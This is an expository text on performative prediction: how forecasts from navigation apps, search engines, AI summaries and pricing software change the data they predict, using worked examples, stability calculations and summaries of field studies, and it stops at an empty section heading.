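A navigation app's influence on traffic can grow as more drivers use it, even if its software stays the same. When a few hundred drivers in a city follow its advice, traffic barely changes, but when half of all drivers do, the advice changes the travel times that the app was predicting. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests in passing that the sensitivity ε of a traffic forecasting app can be thought of as proportional to its number of users.

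### Two roads and one forecast

Suppose that two roads, A and B, lead from a suburb to the city centre, and that without guidance A is 10 minutes slower than B. The app publishes a forecast of this gap, θ, in minutes. The larger the forecast gap, the more of the app's users leave A for B, which makes A faster and B slower. If m is the adoption share, here the fraction of drivers who act on the forecast, let the realized gap be

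10 − 2mθ.

If every driver followed the app, each extra minute in the forecast would shorten the gap by two minutes (an invented figure). If one in five did, it would shorten the gap by 0.4 minutes. Each week the operator measures the gap and publishes it as the next forecast. Retraining with a squared loss does exactly this when the model is a single number. As in the coin example, the stability ratio ρ equals the sensitivity, which here is 2m, where m is the share of drivers who follow the app. It reaches the convergence theorem's limit of 1 when half the drivers follow the app.

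| Adoption share, m | Stability ratio, ρ | Stable forecast | Full retraining, starting from 0 | Moving halfway each time, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.09 | 10, 9, 9.1, 9.09 | 5, 7.25, 8.26, 8.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.14 | 10, 6, 7.6, 6.96 | 5, 6.5, 6.95, 7.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.55 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | 5, 4.5, 4.55, 4.55 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.33 | 10, −10, 30, −50 | 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.13 |

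When m = 0.2, a forecast that B will be 10 minutes faster than A sends enough drivers to B to cut the gap to 6 minutes. The next forecast, 6 minutes, sends fewer drivers to B, and the gap widens to 7.6 minutes. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the gap agree at 7.14 minutes. When m = 0.6, the same 10-minute forecast sends so many drivers to B that B becomes two minutes slower than A. The next forecast sends drivers back to A, and each swing is 1.2 times as large as the last.

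The swings cannot grow forever, because the number of drivers who switch cannot exceed the number who follow the app. If the response levels off once the forecast gap reaches 10 minutes in either direction, the forecasts at m = 0.6 eventually alternate between 12.4 and −2 minutes. Drivers would find A jammed one week and B slightly slower the next, and the forecast would be wrong both times.

If an operator tries the app on 5 per cent of drivers, the forecasts settle within a few rounds, and the operator may reasonably conclude that retraining is safe. But even in the pilot, each forecast minute takes 0.1 minutes off the gap. If this effect grows in proportion to the number of users, it will reach a full minute when 50 per cent of drivers use the app.

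Strict proportionality is only a first approximation, because the remaining drivers also react. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (Storch, Schröder and Timme, 2020) models commuters who either share traffic information through an app or rely on experience, and shows that the two groups can separate onto different routes. In the two-road example, suppose that the 40 per cent without the app are used to a gap of 10 minutes, and that some of them return to A when it narrows, responding as strongly per driver as the app's users. For each minute the gap falls below 10, enough of them return to add 0.8 minutes back. This reduces the net effect of a forecast minute from 1.2 minutes to 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, so retraining now converges, to a gap of 6 minutes. Under this assumption, the net effect exceeds 1 minute only when more than 75 per cent of drivers follow the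 app.

Congestion can have the opposite effect. On a road near capacity, each extra car adds more delay than the one before, so diverting the same number of drivers changes the gap more at rush hour than at noon. A pilot at quiet times would therefore underestimate ε, even if the operator correctly scaled up the result for higher adoption.

### Self-negating and self-fulfilling feedback

A forecast that route A will be slow makes it faster because drivers avoid it, so Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give traffic as an example of self-negating prediction. In Hardt's video platform example, the feedback is self-fulfilling because a high prediction lengthens viewing.

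When feedback is self-negating and continuous, the realized gap falls steadily as the forecast rises, so the two agree at exactly one value. In the example, this value is 10/(1 + 2m), and it exists however many people use the app. At m = 0.6 it is 4.55. Because this forecast is exactly right, no other forecast has a lower loss, and the stable model is also the optimal one. It also leaves the two roads closer to balance than the stable forecast at m = 0.2 does. Retraining fails to reach this forecast only because it overshoots.

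The operator can avoid this by moving the forecast only part of the way towards the latest measured gap. If each update covers a fraction s of the distance, it multiplies the error by

1 − s(1 + 2m).

The forecasts converge if s is below 2/(1 + 2m), which is 0.91 at m = 0.6 and 0.67 if everyone follows the app. With half-steps (s = ½) and m = 0.6, each update cuts the error to a tenth of its previous size, as the last column of the table shows. When the app has few users, half-steps converge more slowly than full retraining. At m = 0.05, full retraining is almost exact after two rounds, while half-steps are still off by 0.4 minutes after four.

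For a squared loss, a partial update is a gradient step, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a convergence guarantee for gradient steps only when ρ is below 1. Their proof has to cover responses in any direction. It bounds the difference between the gradient on today's data and the gradient on the data the stable model would produce, and once ρ reaches 1, that difference could be large enough to cancel or reverse the step. In the two-road example, the measured gap differs from the forecast by 1 + 2m times the forecast's true error, so the difference in gradients makes the step too long but leaves its direction correct.

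How often to release a new model also depends on whether feedback is weak enough for convergence to be proved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, within that range, stronger feedback favours refining a model on many records before each release, which brings each release close to full retraining. When feedback is stronger than this and self-negating, full retraining causes the overshoot, and small, frequent corrections work better.

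Small corrections do not help if strong feedback is self-fulfilling, as on the video platform when each extra minute of predicted viewing brings more than one extra minute of actual viewing. If the outcome is 10 + kθ, with k greater than 1, a partial update multiplies the error by

1 + s(k − 1),

which is more than 1 for every positive s. With k = 1.2 the stable forecast is −50, and half-steps from zero give 5, 10.5 and 16.55, moving further away each time. A smaller s only slows the departure. To approach −50, the forecaster would have to lower the forecast every time the outcome turned out higher than predicted, which nobody would do without already knowing how strong the feedback was. And since nobody can watch a video for a negative time, the real forecasts would climb until viewers ran out of hours.

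The traffic app and the video platform both have a stability ratio of 1.2. A more cautious update rule would stabilise the traffic app but not the video platform. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the size of the response.

### Old information and quick drivers

Real apps update their guidance more often than once a week. Google Maps bases its routes on both current and historical traffic, according to *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Cabannes and colleagues, 2021). An app may also propose a new route during the journey if congestion ahead would lengthen the trip, and *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) therefore describes navigation apps as active traffic managers. Forecasts can thus change traffic, which then changes the next forecasts, within a single rush hour and without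 any retraining. The theorem does not cover this loop, because the parameters stay fixed while the inputs change. Like the weekly forecasts, the loop can overshoot because drivers respond to road conditions that their own choices are about to change.

The age of the information then matters as much as the number of users. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) presents a model of two roads and a simulation of individual drivers. Traffic returns to balance after a disturbance when the information is slightly outdated, but congestion oscillates between the roads once the delay exceeds a critical value.

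A standard equation for delayed corrections shows how delay and adoption combine. Let x be the number of cars by which one road exceeds its balanced share, and suppose that drivers correct the imbalance at a rate k, using information that is τ minutes old:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ).

The imbalance dies out if kτ is below π/2, about 1.57, and grows if kτ is above it. If k is 0.05 per minute when 20 per cent of drivers follow the app, the imbalance dies out as long as the information is less than about 31 minutes old. If k grows in proportion to adoption, the limit at 60 per cent is about 10 minutes. Live updates therefore damp the feedback, but an app with more users needs fresher data to stay equally stable. Even live speeds leave some delay, because a driver who chooses road B now may take 15 minutes to reach its bottleneck, and the speeds measured there don't reflect that choice until then.

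The same paper proposes two remedies. The first is to average travel times over a longer period, which prevents a brief peak from sending everyone to the other road, much as a partial update does. The second is to withhold the information from some drivers, which amounts to lowering m. If only half of the users at m = 0.6 received the forecast, ρ in the weekly example would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

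Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, also found oscillation in a model of real-time routing, with drivers continually switching between highways to shorten their trips. They propose making travellers react more slowly to congestion. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) looks instead at changing what drivers are told. Its model has several parallel routes between one origin and one destination, and the share of drivers on each route is assumed to vary smoothly with the information they receive. For a certain class of messages based on traffic density, the paper proves that there is a single equilibrium and that traffic returns to it, with no route becoming congested as it does. In its numerical example, such messages also reduce total travel time without losing credibility, which matters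 because drivers can stop following an app that they catch misleading them.

### Simulated cities at different adoption shares

All the models above reduce a city to a few roads. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning peak on the full street networks of Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated the trips from GPS records of private cars and obtained routes for them from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They raised the share of guided cars from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten runs at each step. Unguided drivers also looked for the fastest route, but their estimates of each street's travel time had random errors.

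As more drivers used guidance, the number of road segments in use first rose, by about 1 per cent at most, then fell once the share of guided drivers passed 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the city and the service. When every driver was guided, the number was 12 to 14 per cent lower than without guidance in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent lower in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent lower in Rome.

The effect on carbon dioxide emissions in heavy traffic varied more. In Rome, emissions were lowest when between 20 and 70 per cent of drivers followed the app, depending on the service. At higher shares, four of the six services raised emissions above the level without guidance, Bing Maps by as much as 9.1 per cent. In Milan, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed Google Maps or the TomTom services, and at full adoption they were 19 to 22 per cent below the level without guidance.

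These figures describe the deployment shift at each adoption share but are less informative about sensitivity. The services do differ, however. In Milan, neither Mapbox nor Bing Maps ever saved more than about 12 per cent, so if all drivers there followed the same service, replacing either of these two with Google Maps would change emissions by about 7 percentage points or more. With no users, the replacement would change nothing. Successive versions of one app presumably differ much less than rival companies' products.

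Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical traffic on a future date, so the recommendations never reacted to jams in the simulation. They suspect that a feedback loop would concentrate traffic further and that their results are underestimates. This is possible, but the simulation doesn't show it. Guidance based on live data would also direct drivers away from crowded roads as they slowed. Whether this would correct the concentration or overshoot depends on the delay and strength of the response.

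Experience with the navigation apps of the 2010s suggests that live data do spread traffic. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a thesis that combines case studies with game theory and simulation, concludes that these apps spread congestion through the road network. The two findings are compatible if apps concentrate drivers on the same major roads under normal conditions and scatter them onto smaller ones when those roads jam.

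Other simulations found that guidance works best when an intermediate share of drivers follows it. In *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics on a* (2024), traffic improved when 30 to 60 per cent of drivers followed dynamic routing. The study used an epidemic model, in which congestion spread most slowly relative to how fast it cleared when the share was 40 per cent.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) shows that an operator could easily miss the harm done when a high share of drivers have a routing app. It simulates a choice between two routes, the faster of which has little capacity, with a demand of 2,100 vehicles in each 15-minute run. When too many drivers have the app, the fast route fills up and the queue backs onto the access road. Fewer cars then reach the two routes, so total travel time on them falls.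 An operator who measured only those two routes would record an improvement, even though cars were waiting on the access road.

### Measurements on real roads

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial that Google ran in ten large US cities. In each city, the team chose about 100 regularly congested road segments. On some days Google Maps used its normal algorithm, and on others it used a version that penalized those segments and so preferred alternatives with similar travel times. Because the whole city switched between versions together, the team could measure the effect on all traffic, including drivers without the app.

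Fewer than 2 per cent of the observed trips received a different route. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2 per cent. Speeds across all affected segments, including those that the diverted cars used instead, rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent at the morning and afternoon peaks.

Because each city ran under both algorithms, the trial compares two points on a real distribution map, which is rare. It doesn't give a value for ε, because calculating ε requires the size of the change in the algorithm's parameters as well as the change in traffic. The trial also doesn't show that diverting 2 per cent of cars speeds up a road by 2 per cent, because the diverted trips were a small share of all trips in the city but may have been a much larger share of the traffic on the hundred chosen segments.

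The press article *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that diverted trips took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest route. In Los Angeles, where the trial diverted traffic from motorways, speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 4.6 per cent. Michael Manville, an urban planner who did not take part, says that removing a few cars from a main road close to saturation makes a noticeable difference. If he is right, the sensitivity ε is largest on the roads where drivers most want guidance.

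According to the same account, the team deliberately kept its changes marginal. Alexandre Bayen, one of the researchers, explains that when roads flow much better, they attract people who would not otherwise have driven, and the new traffic cancels the gain. This response might take months, and a trial that switches algorithms daily cannot detect it.

Navigation apps have so far done little to spread drivers deliberately across routes. Arora and Kreidieh write that all the leading navigation products find good routes for individual vehicles but that none yet optimises routing for the whole system. Apps offer alternatives, usually no more than three, but Cornacchia and colleagues expect these to reduce the concentration of traffic only slightly, because the alternatives use the same efficient roads. They also considered system-wide optimisation out of reach because an app can't force drivers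 to comply, but Google's trial suggests that modest gains do not require full compliance.

Evidence of harm from diverted traffic consists mostly of local reports. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* lists several French towns where traffic moved from main roads to secondary roads that were not built for it. Residents blamed the apps, although car counts can't show why each driver turned off. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the town of Newtown studied such cut-through traffic for about a year and then made one small street, Hall Lane, one-way. The diversion there largely stopped. This also changed the distribution map, since the same app would now produce different traffic.

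These towns describe steady diversion, with cars taking the same shortcuts day after day, as would happen if a large deployment shift occurred under a stable forecast. Oscillation between roads is common in models but hard to find in field measurements. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because road sensors can detect a jam that moves back and forth but not which drivers were following an app.

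California has ordered an independent study of third-party navigation apps. The bill became law on 14 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2015* (2026). The April 2026 version, summarised in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026), called for a comprehensive study of displaced congestion, wear on local infrastructure and safety across the state's roads, but the final law requires a pilot study in one region.

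## Search rankings, AI answers and the websites that supply them

Google could measure the effect of its routing algorithm because it could switch every driver in a city to another version. Outside researchers can't change a search engine's algorithm, but they can alter the results pages in volunteers' browsers and record what the volunteers click. Such experiments have measured how much a dominant search engine can change which links its users click, and how many visits websites lose when an AI-written answer appears above their links.

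### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in its users' data by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over the firm's N users. Here z(u) is user u's data under the present algorithm, z_f(u) is what the same user's data would be if the firm switched to algorithm f, and F is the set of changes under consideration. The investigator chooses which data to look at, for instance how long people watch a certain kind of video, and how to measure distance. The formula doesn't require anyone to decide which market the firm is in or who its rivals are. Those questions are hard to settle for digital platforms, so Hardt and colleagues propose the measure for antitrust cases.

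Performative power P limits how far any algorithm in F can shift the data from its present distribution. Matching each user with the same user under another algorithm is one way of turning one distribution into the other, so the W₁ distance between them is at most P. But P is a total, while the sensitivity ε is a rate per unit of change in the parameters, so P can be small even when ε is large if F contains only tiny adjustments.

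### Learning and steering

Suppose model φ is in use and the firm considers replacing it with θ. The loss of θ once deployed, which the theory calls its performative risk, splits into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A firm is learning when it lowers Risk(θ, D(φ)), the loss of θ on today's data. It is steering when it lowers the bracketed term, the change in loss caused by θ changing the data. In Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, moving from the stable model, 0.222, to the optimal one, 0.25, raises the loss on today's data by 0.0008, but the resulting change in the coin lowers the loss by 0.0014. A video platform could steer by recommending addictive videos, or by rewarding creators whose videos are all alike, because their audiences are easier to predict.

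Hardt and colleagues prove that performative power limits what steering can gain. If the loss changes by at most L_z when a record changes by one unit, a model fitted to the data from any earlier deployment has, once deployed, a loss at most

4L_zP

above the lowest that any model can reach. By the definition of P, every model in F keeps the data within P of the present data, so any two models' data are at most 2P apart. Moving the fitted model from the old data to its own data therefore raises its loss by at most 2L_zP. On the old data it did at least as well as the optimal model, and the optimal model's loss can differ by at most another 2L_zP between the old data and its own.

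A firm with little power can therefore just fit its present data. But a firm that can do this doesn't necessarily have little power, because users may change a great deal in ways that don't affect the loss. If P is small, the data stay within a small region during retraining, but retraining might still not converge.

### Monopoly and competition

Hardt and colleagues relate power to competition using a model in which people change their features to obtain a favourable decision, as video creators might to obtain a recommendation. Nobody spends more on these changes than their surplus, s, which is how much more the decision is worth to them than their best alternative. If one unit of spending moves a person's data by at most L, a monopolist's power is at most 2Ls. The factor of two arises because people may already have moved as far as they will go in one direction, and a new rule could draw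 them equally far in another. Better alternatives reduce s and therefore the firm's power. A firm that can set a separate rule for each person has the most power, because it can move each person as far as they will go.

Competition can remove this power completely. In the model, two firms offer the same service, accept everyone above a threshold, and lose all their users to a rival with a lower one. In equilibrium, both use the lowest threshold at which they don't lose money. If one firm raises its threshold, its users switch to the other instead of changing their features, because the old threshold still applies there. This result depends on users being able to switch freely.

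Even when no single firm has power, the users' data still reflect the threshold the firms share. Hardt and colleagues also consider users who pick one of C firms at random, so each firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. With many such firms, the market approaches a model that is performatively stable under the monopolist's distribution map. If the firms colluded, their powers would add up, and they would choose the performatively optimal model instead. The data can thus respond strongly to a group of firms while responding weakly to each one.

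### An experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and demoting rival services. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. The case depended on how far a search engine can redirect visitors by rearranging a page. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) set out to measure this effect.

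The researchers approached 85 people personally or by email and asked them to install a Chrome extension. Between September 2023 and January 2024, whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the results page for about 40 milliseconds and randomly chose whether and how to rearrange it. On Google, it might swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, do both, or change nothing. The extension recorded 56,971 click events, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning, almost all from Google.

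In the original order, 43 per cent of clicks went to the first result. When the extension moved that result to second place, its share fell to 24 per cent. The table lists this and other changes.

| Change to the page | Loss of clicks for the result that Google ranked first |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | more than 50% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
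| Moved down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Moved down one place, advertisements and shopping box added | 66% |

The figures for boxes and advertisements are less certain because they come from the 3.2 per cent of events where Google would have shown a shopping box. There were fewer than 2,000 of these events, divided among the different arrangements.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the 66 per cent figure to estimate Google's power over a rival price-comparison site. They assume that 80 per cent of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70 per cent of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and that the average effect at these positions is a fifth smaller than 66 per cent. Google could then influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). They call this estimate conservative, but it combines the effects of demotion and added advertisements.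 Using the 44 per cent figure for demotion alone reduces the estimate to about 20 per cent.

The experiment estimates one side of the sensitivity condition. Swapping the top two results changes the first one's chance of a click by 0.19, so the click data under the two arrangements are at least 0.19 apart in W₁, if a click counts as 1. Calculating ε would require dividing this distance by the change in the search engine's parameters that would produce the same swap. The extension reorders the page without touching those parameters, so nobody outside Google knows the size of that change. If the engine scores two results almost equally, a tiny change in its parameters could swap them, and ε would be very large.

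The experiment also doesn't measure slower responses. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that an altered results page doesn't affect how a participant behaves in later searches, and 85 people's clicks are too few to make website owners rewrite their pages. If Google changed its ranking for everyone, website owners would adapt to the new ranking.

Under every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tried are close to performatively stable. A search engine that ranked results by their clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. The convergence theorem allows only one stable model when the stability ratio ρ is below 1, so such an engine would not meet the theorem's conditions. The rankings are not equally good, however. Google's first choice drew more clicks in first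 place than the other results did when they were put there, which suggests that it was more relevant.

### Clicks when an AI summary appears

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates from websites and shows on some results pages, usually with links to the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing data in which users clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The overviews may not have caused the whole difference, because they don't appear at random. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol, for example, may not need to visit a website even if Google shows no summary.

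Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by assigning participants to groups at random. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and followed each for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. One group saw Google as usual. For another group, a browser extension removed every AI overview and moved the other results up. A smaller group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

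Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of queries. On those queries, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, against 0.61 for people whose extension had removed it, a fall of 38 per cent. Searches that showed the overview were also 33 per cent more likely to end without any click. On queries that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Seeing overviews did not change how many searches people made, so extra searches did not make up for the lost visits. If searches without an overview also average about 0.61 clicks, overviews reduce clicks on ordinary results by about 16 per cent across all searches.

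PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a June 2026 revision puts the fall in clicks at 39.8 per cent and the rise in searches without a click at 34.5 per cent. Agarwal and Sen add in ProMarket that visitors who clicked through stayed about as long with overviews as without, which appears to contradict Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of all clicks. Participants without overviews rated their searches as highly as those with them, although a two-week survey may miss small time savings.

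Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied Wikipedia, which receives more than 130 billion page views a year. They compared English articles with the same articles in other languages, before and after Google introduced overviews in the United States, and found that the English articles lost traffic. They expect the loss per overview to be larger than their estimate, because many searches for these articles showed no overview. Agarwal and Sen object that something else may have affected English articles in the same period. Overviews also don't hurt every website. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention evidence that they raised activity on Reddit, a discussion site that overviews cite often and that has a data-sharing agreement with Google.

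Publishers quote larger figures, but these are weaker evidence about the cause. UCLA Anderson Review reports that up to 68 per cent of Google searches in the United States ended without a click to an outside website in the first four months of 2026. It also reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, after which the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. But that period began two years before AI overviews reached American users, and the figure is not compared with traffic at a similar site unaffected by them.

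All these studies compare search with overviews to search without them, so they measure deployment shift, not sensitivity. Estimating sensitivity would require showing comparable users overviews from two versions of Google's model. The experiment suggests that design matters, since most of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. The AI Mode group comes closest to a test of a second system, and participants who stayed in it visited publishers much less than the control group. But many people dropped out or installed other extensions to escape AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

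### Questions on Stack Overflow

Since late 2022, programmers have been able to ask ChatGPT questions in private instead of posting them on Stack Overflow, where other programmers answer in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Del Rio-Chanona and her colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since some users of the comparison sites also had ChatGPT. Experienced and inexperienced users reduced their posts by similar amounts, and the ratings of the remaining posts did not change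 significantly.

Stack Overflow's public records show that the decline continued, and by 2025 users were asking fewer questions a month than in 2009, the site's first full year. Activity was already slipping before ChatGPT, and these later counts have no comparison group, so they can't be used to measure how much of the fall ChatGPT caused. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) found no similar decline in programming communities on Reddit, which they attribute to stronger social ties there. ChatGPT's effect on a forum may depend on what people visit it for besides answers.

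These figures also measure deployment shift. They compare a world with ChatGPT to one without it, so they don't show whether GPT-4 changed the number of questions more than its predecessor had.

### When the data depend on earlier models

If people stop writing for a website because it gets fewer visitors, later AI systems have less new material to draw on. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe a related process called the sampling feedback loop. Decisions based on a model shrink a group's share of the training data, and in extreme cases the group disappears from the data. The distribution map D(θ) assigns the same data to a model whenever the model is in use, so it cannot represent changes that build up over time in this way.

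Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map. The data in round t depend on the model in use and on the data of the round before:

d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

They limit both influences with one number, the joint sensitivity, written here as ε_J to keep it apart from ε:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε_J W₁(d, d′) + ε_J ‖θ − θ′‖.

Retraining then converges if ε_J(1 + β/γ) is below 1. When β and γ are equal, ε_J must be below 0.5, whereas Theorem 3.5 only requires ε to be below 1. In one example, a model forecasts a single number with squared loss, and the next outcome is 1 plus ε_J times the sum of the previous outcome and the forecast. Retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome, so each round multiplies any error by 2ε_J. With ε_J = 0.6, errors grow by 20% every round.

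Waiting for the data to settle before each retraining doesn't help in this example. If the forecast stays one unit higher, the outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round and another 0.36 in the second, and the total rise approaches 1.5. In general, the long-run response can be as large as ε_J/(1 − ε_J), which is 9 when ε_J is 0.9. A two-week browser experiment records only the beginning of such a response, so it could show a small immediate effect even when the system's long-run sensitivity is too large for retraining to converge.

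This kind of history doesn't always make retraining less stable. Brown and colleagues also describe a population in which only a share δ responds to the new model each round, while the rest of the data stay as they were. In the two-road example with an adoption share of 0.6, full retraining multiplied the forecast error by −1.2, so the forecasts swung more and more widely. If only half the response occurred each week, the factor would be 0.5 − 0.6, or −0.1, and the forecasts would settle quickly. The slow response has the same effect as the half-steps in that example.

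Restoring an old model does not immediately restore its data, but Brown and colleagues prove that the data eventually return if ε_J is below 1. Each round removes at least a fraction 1 − ε_J of the remaining difference. With ε_J = 0.9 and one round a year, removing nine tenths of the difference could take 22 years. The loss can be permanent only if ε_J is 1 or more, because then the difference between two states of the data may not shrink even under the same model.

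An invented forum shows how this can happen. Each year, the number of contributors moves halfway towards the level that the forum's traffic supports, as long as at least half of the original contributors remain. That level is 100 per cent of the original number without AI answers, and 30 per cent once AI answers take 70 per cent of the visits. If fewer than half remain, too many questions go unanswered, and half of the remaining contributors leave each year whatever the traffic.

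| Year | Contributors if AI answers stay | If AI answers end after year 1 | If AI answers end after year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 48% | 83% | 48% |
| 3 | 24% | 91% | 24% |
| 4 | 12% | 96% | 12% |

Ending the AI answers after one year saves the forum, but ending them after two does not. If AI answers took only 38 per cent of the visits, the number of contributors would never fall below 62 per cent, and the forum could recover at any time. The studies of clicks and questions can't show whether real websites have such a threshold, because AI answers have remained in use and contributors have had no chance to return.

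Other causes could push a site below its threshold. Lee and Zrnic point out that in models with a history, past deployments still fully determine the environment. If a forum lost contributors because of its moderation rules, it would look in such a model as though the AI had driven them away.

Farina and Perdomo's no-regret guarantee would not reflect the damage, because the records used to compare models don't include answers that contributors never wrote. Brown and colleagues' definition of an optimal model does account for lost data, because it is based on each model's loss after the data have settled under that model. But when ε_J is 1 or more, the data may settle in different places depending on where they started, and the definition no longer identifies a best model.

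### Training on model-written text

As people write less in public, a growing share of new text may come from language models, and developers may train later models on it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate new texts, fine-tuned the next model on those, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the models produced nonsense. Each generation learns from a finite sample, so a rare phrase missing from one sample is unlikely to reappear in the next.

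Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage depends on discarding the old data. In linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replace the previous generation's. If each generation instead adds its data to all the earlier data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. Their experiments with small language models and image models showed the same difference.

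Both results are two years old and come from models far smaller than current ones. Hardt's 2026 calculation, in which a steady supply of real text keeps models from drifting, is consistent with the second result. But his real text comes from a fixed source, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues' original data never go out of date. An archive of Stack Overflow can protect a model against collapse, but it contains no answers about software released after programmers stopped posting there.

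## Pricing software used by competing sellers

A search engine or a navigation app belongs to one company, so researchers can estimate its influence by changing that one system. In most markets several sellers set prices, and each seller's software learns from sales that also depend on its rivals' prices. A seller that tests new software while its rivals keep theirs may find almost no effect on the market, even if the effect is large once all the sellers use similar software.

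### Ten sellers and one price

Suppose that N sellers each use software to forecast next month's going price for a product, and set their own prices accordingly. High forecasts lead to high asking prices, which push the going price up. Let the going price be

y = 1 + a(θ₁ + … + θ_N),

where θᵢ is seller i's forecast and a, the influence of a single seller, is 0.15. Each month every seller retrains with a squared loss, which here means that its next forecast is the price it has just seen. Since they all see the same price, they share one forecast, θ, from the first retraining onwards. Each round replaces θ with 1 + Naθ and so multiplies any error by Na.

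| Sellers, N | Factor per round, Na | Shared forecast, starting from 0 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1, 1.15, 1.17, 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 1, 1.90, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1, 2.05, 3.15, 4.31 | does not settle |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1, 2.50, 4.75, 8.13 | does not settle |

Suppose one of ten sellers tests whether retraining is safe while its nine rivals keep their forecasts at 1. Each unit added to its forecast raises the price by 0.15, so the seller correctly measures its own stability ratio as 0.15, and its forecast settles at 2.76 within a few rounds. But when all ten sellers retrain, the ratio is 1.5, and the price climbs until something outside the model, such as the buyers' budgets, stops it.

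The number of sellers does not cause this by itself. A high forecast may lead one seller to raise its price and another to cut its price and take customers from the rest. If each seller's influence is +0.15 or −0.15 with equal probability, independently of the others, the influences of ten sellers largely cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) size of the factor is then 0.15 × √10, or about 0.47, and it exceeds 1 in only about 2 per cent of such markets. If the signs of any two sellers' influences have a correlation r, the typical factor is

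a√(N(1 + (N − 1)r)).

For ten sellers this exceeds 1 once r is above about 0.38. With no correlation, it would take 45 sellers.

A shared supplier may also make sellers retrain at the same time, which matters when feedback is self-negating. Suppose each of the ten sellers has an influence of −0.15. If they all retrain at once, each round multiplies the error by −1.5 and the forecasts swing more and more widely. If they take turns, each responds to the price that results from the previous seller's change, and the forecasts settle at 0.4. Taking turns doesn't help when all the influences are positive, because each seller's increase leads the next seller to make another.

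### Conditions for several learners

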